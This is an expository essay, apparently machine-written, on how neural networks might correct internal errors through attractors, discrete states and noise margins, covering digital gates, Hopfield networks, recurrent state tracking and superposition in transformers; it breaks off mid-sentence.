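# Discrete States and Internal Error Correction in Neural Networks

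## Noise margins, attractors and the parts of a transformer

Internal error correction in a neural network is any process by which later parts of the network reduce disturbances in the signals they receive from earlier parts. The idea comes from digital electronics. Each gate in a digital circuit takes in a slightly wrong voltage and outputs a more accurate one, so a processor can chain billions of operations without the errors adding up. Neural networks are not designed this way. Their internal signals, called activations, are real numbers, and ordinary training does not force them into a few discrete values. Researchers have nonetheless reported behaviour that looks partly digital, such as internal states that settle, regions in which small changes have almost no effect, and later layers that compensate for damage to earlier ones. Whether any of this counts as error correction matters to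 researchers who study the internals of networks. A network that uses a few discrete values is easier to describe than one in which small differences matter, but a network that corrects disturbances may also undo the ones that researchers introduce to study it.

### The digital gate

A digital gate represents 0 by a low voltage and 1 by a high one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), the notes to a lecture on computer hardware, explains that if a single line divided low from high, only precise and expensive parts could correctly sort voltages close to it. Designers therefore fix four levels. For outputs, they set the highest voltage a gate may produce as a 0 and the lowest it may produce as a 1. For inputs, they set the highest voltage a gate must accept as a 0 and the lowest it must accept as a 1. The output limits are stricter than the input limits, and the gap between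 them is the noise margin, the amount of disturbance a signal can take and still count as the same value at the next stage.

In an example circuit with a 3 V supply, each gate must output at most 0.3 V for a 0 and at least 2.7 V for a 1. The gates accept inputs up to 0.9 V as 0 and inputs of at least 2.1 V as 1. The noise margin is therefore 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 V for a 0 and 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6 V for a 1.

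These numbers determine the shape of the gate's transfer curve, the plot of output voltage against input voltage. Consider a buffer, a gate that repeats its input. Inputs from 0 to 0.9 V must produce outputs between 0 and 0.3 V, so the curve has to be nearly flat there, and the same is true at the top end. Between 0.9 and 2.1 V, the output has to rise from 0.3 V or less to 2.7 V or more, an average slope of at least 2. The flat ends shrink errors, but they require a steep middle, which amplifies any difference between signals that fall there. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, which is why, as MIT OpenCourseWare points out, nobody can build a digital gate from resistors, capacitors and inductors alone, without a nonlinear component.

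The lecture contrasts this with a chain of analogue blocks that copy or invert a picture, with the brightness of each point encoded as a voltage. Each block adds a small error. Since every voltage stands for some shade of grey, a slightly wrong voltage is a valid signal for a slightly different picture, and later blocks have nothing to correct it against. If such a chain has 25 stages and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 V, the variances add and the standard deviation at the end is √25 × 0.1 = 0.5 V. If the noise is Gaussian, a 0 that starts at 0.3 V ends above 0.9 V about 12% of the time. With a restoring gate at every stage, each stage starts from 0.3 V or less, so an error needs a single disturbance of more than 0.6 V, which is six standard deviations. Gaussian noise that large in the harmful direction occurs about once in a billion tries, or once in 40 million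 runs of the whole chain. Lengthening the chain to 100 stages doubles the analogue spread to 1 V and raises the digital chain's risk of error to about one in 10 million runs.

### Attractors in one dimension

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory of restoration before such circuits were common. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, carried each bit on a whole bundle of wires. If nearly all the wires are on, the bundle means 1, and if nearly all are off, it means 0. To clean up a bundle, he grouped its wires at random into threes and sent each group through a majority gate, which switches on when at least two of its three inputs are on. Let *a* be the fraction of wires that are on. All three wires in a group are on with probability *a*³, and exactly two with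 probability 3*a*²(1 − *a*), so the fraction on the way out is about

g(*a*) = 3*a*² − 2*a*³.

If a bundle starts with 30% of its wires on, applying the map repeatedly reduces that fraction to 0.216, 0.120, 0.040 and then 0.005. A bundle that starts at 70% rises towards 1 in the same way.

A fixed point is a value that the map g leaves unchanged, and g has three of them, at 0, ½ and 1. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which nearby states return when the same update acts on them repeatedly. Here 0 and 1 are attractors, but ½ is not, because a bundle at 0.51 drifts away from it. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end in it, so the basin of 0 is everything below ½.

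Contraction means that an update shrinks the distance between two nearby states, and two states can be in the same basin without contracting at every step. The slope of g is 6*a*(1 − *a*), which is below 1 only when *a* is less than about 0.21 or more than about 0.79. Two bundles that start at 0.25 and 0.30 both end at 0, but the first step takes them to 0.156 and 0.216, so the gap between them grows from 0.05 to 0.06 before it starts to close. An experimenter who compares two nearby activations across a single layer could therefore miss an attractor. Contraction also doesn't guarantee that a system can store information. The map that halves every number contracts everywhere, but repeating it drives every signal to zero. Von Neumann noted that restoring only one level destroys information, because a system with a single stable state can store nothing.

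### Computing with faulty parts

So far the majority gates have been perfect. Von Neumann also considered gates that each give the wrong output with probability ε, including the gates that do the correcting. If each of the three inputs is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). For ε below 1/6, this map has an attractor at a low error rate of roughly ε + 3ε². At 1/6 and above, the only attractor is an error rate of ½, so repeated voting eventually erases the signal. A complete circuit also has to compute between rounds of voting, which adds errors, and his construction for that case needed ε below 0.0073. It also needed a very large number of gates, roughly tripling with each further step of the computation. Using bundles of wires was more efficient. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of about 20,000 wires was enough for any machine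 he thought worth considering.

Later work found exact limits for formulas, circuits in which the output of each gate feeds at most one other gate. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, studied formulas of two-input NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. If each gate's error probability is below (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.09, every Boolean function has a formula that computes it reliably. Above that threshold, formulas can reliably compute only functions that depend on at most one input. Their proof again uses attractors. Below the threshold, repeatedly applying a small tree of NAND gates produces two attractors with a repelling fixed point between them, and all three merge at the threshold. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, showed that mixing in other two-input gates does not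 raise the threshold.

Neurons are a less obvious case because their outputs are continuous. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, considered neurons with two kinds of fault: each connection fails with some probability, and each output carries Gaussian noise. Repetition and voting can handle the failed connections, but not the Gaussian noise, because averaging N copies reduces the noise only by a factor of √N, whereas voting on N copies of a bit makes errors exponentially rarer. They therefore used a code based on grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that help to track an animal's position. A grid code stores a number as a set of phases, roughly its remainders after division by several integers with no common factor. A decoder compares the noisy phases with those of every number on a finite list and picks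 the best match. They proved that, with this code, networks of noisy neurons can compute with arbitrarily small error if both kinds of fault stay below a threshold. They estimate that a code with ten such integers and 3,000 repetitions tolerates a noise level of up to about 1.4 and a failure rate of up to about 0.7, compared with biological values near 0.5 for each.

The neurons in this construction are analogue, but the numbers they carry come from a finite list, which the decoder needs to correct errors. The proof concerns networks deliberately wired to correct errors. It does not show whether brains compute this way or whether ordinary training would find such a code.

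Zlokapa and colleagues distinguish correcting a damaged stored state with reliable machinery from computing with faulty parts, where the repair machinery fails as often as everything else. Hopfield networks are a standard example of the first case. Chaudhuri and Fiete, in *Bipartite expander Hopfield networks as self-decoding high-capacity error correcting codes*, describe them as storing patterns and correcting errors in them through their own dynamics. Neural networks built as physical devices face the second case, and *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) traces their noise to individual hardware neurons and the connections between them. A language model on ordinary chips is closer to the first case, because the digital hardware corrects its own errors and the arithmetic is exact apart from rounding. The disturbances to its signals come mostly from the way the model stores information,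 which makes different signals overlap, along with irrelevant variation in the input and whatever an experimenter adds.

### Restoration, discreteness and margin

A digital gate combines restoration, discreteness and margin. A neural network might have some of these properties without the others, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three. Restoration means that a processing step moves a signal closer to a valid value. Discreteness means that only a few values are valid. Margin is the largest error that the signal can tolerate.

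A network can restore a signal without being discrete. For example, repeatedly applying a map that halves the vertical coordinate and leaves the horizontal one unchanged moves every point in the plane towards the horizontal axis. The axis is therefore an attractor, but every position along it is equally valid, so the map shrinks vertical errors without correcting horizontal ones. A signal can also be discrete without being restored. If someone sends only 0 V and 3 V through the analogue copying blocks, the receiver has a margin for telling the two values apart, but nothing along the way removes the noise.

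A device can have both restoration and discreteness and still have too small a margin to be useful. Von Neumann described a restoring curve shaped like a staircase, with many stable levels instead of two. A device that rounds every voltage to the nearest hundredth of a volt has such a curve. It restores perfectly, but its margin is only 0.005 V, so noise of 0.1 V would move a signal by ten levels.

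Some artificial networks have all three properties. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) studies networks of threshold neurons, which are either on or off, and proves that a run stays exact if every disturbance is smaller than one half, whatever the disturbances' statistical pattern. A disturbance of one half can flip a neuron. Replacing each neuron with several copies multiplies this margin. The guarantee follows from how the network is built, whereas in a trained network each property has to be measured.

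Restoration, discreteness and noise margins require different measurements. To show restoration, one has to compare the error with the distance between valid signals, both before and after a step. A layer that halves both has not restored the signal, because the error is still the same fraction of that distance. To show discreteness, one has to find values between the valid ones that the network does not use or does not stay at. A noise margin is meaningful only when compared with the size of the disturbances that actually occur.

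### The transformer

Most of the evidence on language models concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write what happens to this vector, *x*, in one layer as two additions:

*x*′ = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

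The running vector is called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head scores how relevant the other visible tokens are, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

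Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, which affects how it can correct errors. In one dimension, a layer computes *x* + f(*x*), which has slope 1 + f′(*x*). If the layer adds nothing, a disturbance in the stream passes through at full size. To shrink the disturbance, the layer has to actively cancel some of it by adding something that opposes it.

Two ReLU neurons in a transformer layer can reproduce the transfer curve of the 3 V buffer. The function 2.5 × ReLU(*x* − 0.9) − 2.5 × ReLU(*x* − 2.1) stays at 0 up to *x* = 0.9, rises with a slope of 2.5, and stays at 3 from *x* = 2.1 upwards. The layer would also have to subtract the old *x* from the residual stream. Whether training ever produces this arrangement is an empirical question.

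Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations, as interpretability work often does, but an account of error correction has to include it. Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a block uses it. If the stream grows from layer to layer, a fixed disturbance becomes a smaller share of it, and the blocks respond less to the disturbance. Useful signals from early layers shrink by the same factor, so this effect alone does not count as restoration.

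Researchers usually describe the contents of the stream as features, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles. If two of them have a cosine of 0.1, a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.1 on the other. This interference is the main internal source of noise considered here, and there are formal reasons to think that a network computing in superposition has to suppress it. Researchers look for the directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary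 of directions.

An SAE can suggest what a direction might mean, but researchers have to intervene to learn whether the model uses it. Ablation replaces a component's contribution with zero, its average, or its value on another input. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run to measure the effect, and steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for some behaviour. Each also disturbs a signal partway through the network. If later layers restore signals, a weak response may mean that the variable was unimportant, that the change was within the noise margin, or that later layers corrected it.

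## Recurrent networks that hold a finite set of states

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step it applies the same update to a vector called the hidden state, which it carries forward to the next step. Attractors exist only where one update repeats, so recurrent networks are the most direct place to look for them. Some recurrent networks hold a finite set of states and correct small errors in them, but whether a network does this depends on the form of the update and what the network learned in training.

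### Hopfield networks

The first well-known model of this kind is a memory. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities*, described a network of simple units that recovers a whole stored pattern from a large enough part of it, and he listed error correction among its abilities. In the standard version, each unit has the value +1 or −1, and every pair of units *i* and *j* shares a weight *w*ᵢⱼ. The units update one at a time, each taking the sign of its weighted input:

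*x*ᵢ ← sign(Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ)

To store a set of patterns, one sets each weight to the number of patterns in which the two units agree minus the number in which they differ. Recall then works because the updates keep lowering a quantity called the energy:

*E* = −½ Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

When unit *i* flips, the energy *E* changes by minus the change in *x*ᵢ times the unit's weighted input. The new value has the same sign as that input, so the energy falls. Since each flip lowers the energy and there are finitely many states, the network must eventually stop changing. *In Search of Dispersed Memories* describes the states where it stops as local minima of the energy, which serve as the stored memories.

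Suppose a network of 100 units stores one pattern, and 20 of the units are flipped. Among the other units, about 60 more are right than wrong, so each unit's weighted input is about 60 times its correct value, and every unit takes its correct value at its next update. If 60 units are flipped instead, each input is about −20 times the correct value, and the network settles into the exact reverse of the pattern. The reverse is also an attractor, because changing every sign leaves the energy unchanged. The network always moves towards some attractor, but this corrects the error only if the damaged state is still in the stored pattern's basin.

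Storing more patterns reduces the margin. Each additional random pattern adds a random amount of about ±10 to every unit's input. With 14 patterns, the 13 unwanted contributions have a combined standard deviation of about 36. The signal of 60 in the damaged pattern is then only 1.7 standard deviations, so about 5% of the updates computed from that state have the wrong sign. That is still below the original 20% damage, but 14 patterns is roughly the limit. According to *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding*, the traditional network can store only 0.138 patterns per unit. Later versions with a more strongly nonlinear energy store far more, in some cases exponentially many in the number of units.

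A Hopfield network gets its attractors from a formula. *Learning Attractor Dynamics for Generative Memory* (Wu, Wayne and colleagues, 2018) explains why attractors are harder to learn by gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. To work out how an early step affected the final error, training passes a signal backwards through all the later steps, and each step scales that signal by the same factor as it scales a disturbance. If every step halves disturbances, 20 steps shrink the training signal to about a millionth of its original size. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by designing a memory that they could train without running its attractor dynamics. When they ran the dynamics after training, repeated recall cleaned up images with kinds of noise that had not been used in training.

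### Attractors that hold a graded value

Ordinary training produces directions in which disturbances neither grow nor shrink, and such directions do not weaken the training signal. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four types of recurrent network to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, using three sets of reviews. They searched each network for fixed points, which are hidden states that barely change when there is no input. In their main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 fixed points along a curve. When they started this network from a state typical of normal operation and gave it no input, it settled near the curve within a few steps.

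The position along the curve represents the evidence so far. Words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a disturbance in a given direction by a factor λ, so the disturbance fades with a time constant of 1/|ln λ| steps. This time constant was about 1,000 tokens along the curve (λ = 0.999), about 100 tokens for the next two directions, and shorter for the rest. Over the length of an average Yelp review, about 175 words, a disturbance along the curve keeps 84% of its size, while one in the next two directions keeps about 17%.

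This is a line attractor, like the horizontal axis in the earlier example. The network does not correct drift along the line, because a disturbance in that direction has the same effect as a mildly positive or negative word. If each step adds independent noise, the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of steps, as it does in the chain of analogue picture-copying blocks. This error may not matter for a 175-word review, since the network only has to output which side of the middle it ended on.

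Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in nearly all their networks, although one simple network trained on Yelp reviews also had an unstable oscillation. The line is an approximation. Replacing the true update with its linear version at the nearest fixed point gave an error of around 10% per step, and these errors built up over many steps. This is still a clear example of a trained network with attractors but no discrete states.

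### Noise and finite automata

In principle, the position of a point on a line can encode unlimited information in its decimal places. Noise destroys most of this information, and theorems from the 1990s establish how much computing power noisy networks retain by comparing them with finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. It accepts a string of symbols if it is in one of its designated states after reading the string. The sets of strings that finite automata can accept are called regular languages.

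In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen studied systems whose state is a vector in a bounded region, with noise added at every step. They required the probability of a correct answer to exceed one half by at least a fixed amount for strings of any length. Under a mild continuity condition on the noise, they proved that these systems can recognise only regular languages, even with extremely weak noise, arbitrary real weights and unlimited time. Roughly speaking, noise turns each state into a probability distribution over possible states, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many distributions that differ enough to give different answers. Casey published a proof of a special case in 1996, but Maass and Orponen showed that the proof contained an error.

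They also proved a partial converse. For every regular language over two symbols, there is a recurrent network that recognises it without errors, provided the noise never moves a unit by more than some small fixed amount. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag refer to a fairly large literature on building automata out of analogue networks, and cite Omlin and Giles (1996).

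A single unit shows how a smooth network can hold discrete states. Suppose its update is *h* ← tanh(*wh*), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. If *w* is 0.9, the only attractor is 0, so the unit's value decays to 0 wherever it starts. If *w* is 2, there are attractors near −0.96 and +0.96 with a repelling point at 0 between them, and one step reduces an error of 0.1 to about 0.02. The update therefore has the same shape as a digital gate's transfer curve. Maass and Sontag use the same effect to protect feedforward networks, which have no loops, from noise. They replace each on/off threshold gate in a circuit with a smooth one, then multiply all the weights and thresholds by a factor large enough to keep the gates on the flat parts of their curves despite most of the noise.

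The limit on the size of the noise matters. Gaussian noise is occasionally very large, and Maass and Sontag proved that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. At each step, with at least some small probability *c*, the noise replaces the state with a random one that does not depend on the previous state. The effect of the first symbol therefore shrinks at each step to at most 1 − *c* times its previous size. For long strings, such a network can reliably answer only questions that depend on a fixed number of the most recent symbols, so it cannot reliably compute parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even).

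This result, which also applies to real digital memory, has limited practical effect because it concerns strings of unlimited length. Suppose that a stored bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping at each step, the same error rate as the restoring gate in the earlier example. After *n* steps, the probability that the bit is correct is ½ + ½(1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹)ⁿ, which stays above 75% for about 350 million steps.

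The theorems also do not imply that a trained network is usefully described as an automaton. The number of states that remain distinguishable despite noise may be enormous. For example, a line attractor with a little noise still has a great many. The theorems therefore do not explain why a network would have only a few states.

### How training merges states

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how a small set of states forms during training. Their main task was streaming parity, in which the network reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. An automaton with two states can solve this by switching state at every 1 and keeping the same state at every 0. They trained a network with a single recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units on all sequences of up to 10 symbols. The trained network still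 answered correctly on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

To see what the network had learned, they extracted an automaton from it. They ran the network on every training sequence and recorded the hidden state at the end of each one. They counted two hidden states as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation across all the hidden states. They got the transitions from the network's update, since adding a symbol to a sequence leads from one recorded state to another, and the answer for each state from the output layer.

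They repeated the extraction throughout training. At first, the small random weights gave the automaton only a few states with arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each sequence, so the network was memorising its training data. At about the time the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. Eventually every transition led back to an existing state, and from then on the automaton could process sequences of any length. The error on long sequences dropped suddenly, at the same time for all lengths tested.

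Van Rossem and Saxe use continuity to explain why separate hidden states in a 100-dimensional space can merge, even when training does not directly reward merging. Suppose two sequences call for the same output and have nearby hidden states, but the network gives the correct output for only one. Moving the other sequence's hidden state towards that one also moves its output towards the correct answer. Merging the states is therefore one way to reduce the error, and sometimes the fastest.

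Training can either merge two nearby states or make the output layer ignore the difference between them. In a simplified model, the outcome depends on two quantities. *D* is the squared distance between the states. *S* is the average squared slope of the output along the line between them, multiplied by a constant that depends on the learning rates and on *N*, the number of continuations of the two sequences in the training data. When the two sequences require the same outputs after every continuation, training reduces both *D* and *S* until one of them reaches zero. The difference *D* − *S* stays constant, so the quantity that starts smaller reaches zero first. If *D* starts at 1 and *S* at 4, the states merge when *S* has fallen to 3. If *D* starts at 4 and *S* at 1, the output becomes flat when *D* has fallen to 3, and the states remain separate. If the two sequences ever require different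 outputs, the final distance is always above zero.

Van Rossem and Saxe then relate the starting values to the lengths of the sequences. Let *G* be the factor by which the untrained update shrinks distances, *m* the length of the shorter of the two sequences, and *n* the length of their shortest continuation. Two states that agree on all later outputs merge if

*C* < *N* × *G*ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where *C* is a constant that depends on the network. Since *G* is below 1, small initial weights and longer sequences both make merging easier, because the hidden states then start closer together. If *G* is 0.1, for example, each additional symbol in the sequences multiplies *G*ⁿ⁻ᵐ by ten. It also roughly halves the number of continuations that fit within the limit of 10 symbols, so the right-hand side grows about fivefold.

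The experimental results match the main predictions. In all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged, the two states gave the same future outputs. Merging began only once the sequences reached a certain length. With more training data or smaller initial weights, accuracy on sequences of length 100 jumped from 50% (chance) to 100%. The average distance between hidden states increased throughout training, so the merging was not just a side effect of all the states shrinking together. Similar patterns appeared with tanh units and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states.

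The model does not explain all the results. Many pairs that could have merged did not, perhaps because they never came close enough to interact, so the final automaton had far more than two states. A standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state machine, which gives an auditor a very simple description of the network. However, parity has an exact two-state solution, which the researchers knew in advance. A one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction gave weaker results. Its number of distinct hidden states did not fall, although its attention patterns seemed to merge. The state count also depended on a carefully chosen threshold, since much larger or smaller values gave either one state or the maximum number throughout training.

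Merging shows that the network uses discrete states, but it doesn't directly show that the network corrects errors while it runs. The long tests provide some indirect evidence of correction. The extraction ignores differences of up to 1%, and if the update had enlarged such differences by even 0.1% per step, 10,000 steps would have multiplied them by about 22,000. The network might still have passed small errors along without reducing them, which would be harmless on a computer that adds almost no noise. Distinguishing these cases requires disturbing the hidden state and checking whether the error shrinks.

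### Why some networks cannot correct their states

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, carried out that test and also proved that a large class of recurrent networks must fail it. The class consists of networks with an affine update,

*h* ← *A*(*x*)*h* + *b*(*x*),

in which the matrix *A* and the vector *b* may depend on the current input *x* but not on the hidden state *h*. Many recent alternatives to the transformer have this form, including Mamba and other state-space models as well as linear attention, because a computer can process all the steps of an affine update in parallel.

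The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that a network represents each state *g* of an automaton by a vector *c*_g. Choose an input sequence that brings every state back to itself, such as two 1s in a row in the parity task. A chain of affine steps is itself affine, so the whole sequence acts on the hidden state as *F*(*h*) = *Ah* + *b* for some fixed *A* and *b*. If the network is exact, then *F*(*c*_g) = *c*_g for every state. Subtracting this equation for one state from the same equation for another removes *b* and leaves

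*A*(*c*_g − *c*_g′) = *c*_g − *c*_g′.

The matrix *A* therefore leaves unchanged the difference between any two states' vectors and any linear combination of such differences. If an error δ is one of these combinations, then *F*(*c*_g + δ) = *c*_g + *A*δ = *c*_g + δ, so the network does not reduce it. An affine network can still shrink errors in other directions, but those errors don't turn one state into another. Digital gates need a nonlinear component for the same reason.

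An affine network can reduce errors by shrinking its whole state at each step, but this also brings its states closer together. The parity tracker holds +1 for even and −1 for odd, and multiplies its state by −1 whenever it reads a 1, so an error of 0.1 changes sign but never shrinks. If the tracker also multiplies its state by 0.99 at each step, the error falls to 0.037 after 100 steps, but the states move from ±1 to ±0.37, so the error remains the same fraction of the distance between them. A tanh unit can shrink the error at every step while its two attractors stay fixed. Its update is tanh(2*h*) for a 0 and tanh(−2*h*) for a 1, which switches it from one attractor to the other. Chung and colleagues call such updates state-dependent, because the amount of shrinkage depends on the current hidden state.

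### Spread, separation and crossing time

The theorem still allows an affine network to work for some time. A trained network is never exact, though, and each step adds a small error that the update does not remove. Chung and colleagues measure how close these errors are to causing mistakes, using hidden states as the output layer reads them. The spread *R* is the average distance between a hidden state and the mean of all hidden states that represent the same automaton state. The separation *M* is the smallest distance between two such means. The distinguishability ratio is *q* = *R*/*M*. If *q* is below one half, a hidden state at the average distance is still closer to its own mean than to any other. Half of *M* is therefore the noise margin, and *R* is the typical disturbance.

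If the errors have a consistent direction, they add up in proportion to the number of steps. With an average drift of *d* per step, *R* is about *d* × *t* after *t* steps, and it reaches half the separation at

*T* = ½*M*/*d*.

For a separation of 2 and a drift of 0.005 per step, this crossing time is 1/0.005 = 200 steps. Halving the drift doubles the crossing time. Errors of the same size in random directions would accumulate only with the square root of time, so they would take about 40,000 steps to reach the same level. An affine network can therefore appear reliable in any test shorter than its crossing time.

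### Testing trained networks

Chung and colleagues trained 11 affine and two state-dependent networks on three tasks. Each task is based on a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, and the network has to track the combined result so far. The groups are C2 (parity), C6 (counting modulo 6), and S3 (the six ways of rearranging three objects, where the order of operations matters). Training sequences grew from length 2 to length 60. They then tested the networks on lengths from 100 to 1,000, and the score was the longest length at which accuracy was still at least 90%. The table shows six of the networks, with one and two layers, and gives the best score from 81 training runs in each case. A dash means the network did not complete the training.

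| Network | Update | C2 | C6 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Affine | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Negative Mamba | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated network | Affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh network | State-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated network | State-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

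Both state-dependent networks reached 1,000 on every task, with all three random seeds for the best settings. None of the 11 affine networks reached 1,000 on C6. Seven did on C2, but parity is a weak test of correction because, with only two states, an uncorrected error can keep changing sign without ever exceeding the margin. If a counter's states are evenly spaced on a circle of radius *r*, the margin is *r* for two states but only *r*/2 for six.

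The token-gated network, in which a gate that depends only on the input scales the update, is a more serious exception. With two layers, it reached 1,000 on S3, but not consistently. Its average over three seeds was 467, with a standard deviation of 462. The theorem also applies less directly to two layers, because the second layer's matrix can depend on the first layer's hidden state, so the network as a whole need not be affine. It is unclear whether the successful run corrected errors or only accumulated them slowly, because the researchers used one-layer networks for their detailed measurements.

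The perturbation-recovery test compared two runs of each one-layer network on the same S3 sequence, with a small amount of Gaussian noise added to the hidden state at step 20 of one run. In both state-dependent networks, the difference between the runs shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. By step 1,000, the median difference had fallen to about 0.000005 of its original size in the tanh network and 0.00004 in the state-gated one. In the token-gated network, the difference had grown by a factor of about 400 billion by step 500. The network kept working for that long because the separation between its states grew along with the spread.

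Mamba reduced the difference to 26% of its original size by step 60, but it shrinks all differences, including those between the states it has to tell apart. It failed to learn S3 at all, and its spread was already too large compared with its separation at the start of the longer tests. The perturbation test is therefore evidence of restoration only when combined with a measurement of the separation.

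The distinguishability ratio also helped predict when networks would fail. Across 107 training runs on S3, the time at which *q* crossed one half had a correlation of 0.87 with the longest sequence the network could handle, both on logarithmic scales. The networks failed later than this threshold, at a median *q* of 0.97. These results support the idea that accumulated spread ends the tracking, but they are weaker evidence that the affine update is the cause, because any network will make mistakes once its states overlap. The location of the spread is stronger evidence that the affine update is responsible. In the Negative Mamba and token-gated networks, most of the spread was initially in directions that do not separate states, and it shifted into the separating directions as failure approached. In the state-dependent networks, the spread in the separating directions stayed small.

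To find out what kind of nonlinearity is necessary, Chung and colleagues changed only the function that a simple recurrent network applies after each step. The network reached length 1,000 on S3 with tanh, ReLU and three other functions that act on single numbers or pairs of numbers. It failed with no nonlinearity and with two forms of normalisation, which rescale the whole vector at once. Normalisation is nonlinear, but it shrinks or stretches nearly all directions by the same factor, so it cannot reduce errors without also reducing the differences between states. The researchers present this explanation as an intuition and have not proved it. The ReLU result is consistent with van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, which has the kind of update that can correct errors and worked on sequences a thousand times longer than those it was trained on.

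Chung and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer for comparison. It learned C2 and C6 up to the training length of 60 but did not generalize to length 100, and it never completed training on S3. Their error analysis does not apply to the transformer because, unless looped, a transformer has no hidden state that passes repeatedly through the same update. Its signals pass through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so any error correction has to happen between one layer and the next.

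## Why computing with overlapping features needs error correction

A network without a repeated update can still restore its signals if some of its layers act like digital gates. Superposition, in which features share dimensions, is a reason to expect such layers. These features interfere with each other whenever a layer computes with them, and the interference can grow from layer to layer unless something removes it.

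### Interference within one layer

Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the right answer. If the first two features are active at that strength, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. If all three are, they cancel and every reading is 0. Features can therefore share dimensions only if few of them are active at once, a condition called sparsity.

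An active feature interferes with the reading of another feature by an amount equal to the active feature's strength multiplied by the overlap between its direction and the other feature's readout direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this to bound the worst case. If at most *s* features are active, at strengths of at most 1, and every overlap is below ε/*s*, the total interference stays below ε. Random directions achieve this for *m* features in about *s*² log *m* dimensions. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number of active features takes about four times as many dimensions.

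No choice of directions avoids the overlap altogether. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that when *m* features share *d* dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

(*m* − *d*) / (*d*(*m* − 1)).

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is therefore at least 0.03. Random directions have almost exactly this minimum overlap. Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 matrices from released models, most of them SAE dictionaries, and found average squared overlaps between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum.

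Suppose a feature counts as active if its reading is above ½, so the noise margin is ½. With 9 active features whose errors have random signs, the typical error in a reading is √9 × 0.03 = 0.09, and the margin is 5.6 standard deviations. With 25 active features, the typical error is 0.15 and the margin is 3.3 standard deviations, so about one inactive feature in 2,300 looks active. That error rate is low, but with 10,000 features, about four inactive features still look active on a typical input. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a layer of logic gates has an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ and still fails on most inputs.

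### How interference grows with depth

Now suppose that the next layer takes the readings as they are and writes all 10,000 of them into a new set of directions. In the first layer, only the 25 active features caused interference. In the second, the inactive features do so as well, because each has a strength of about 0.15 instead of 0. The new interference is

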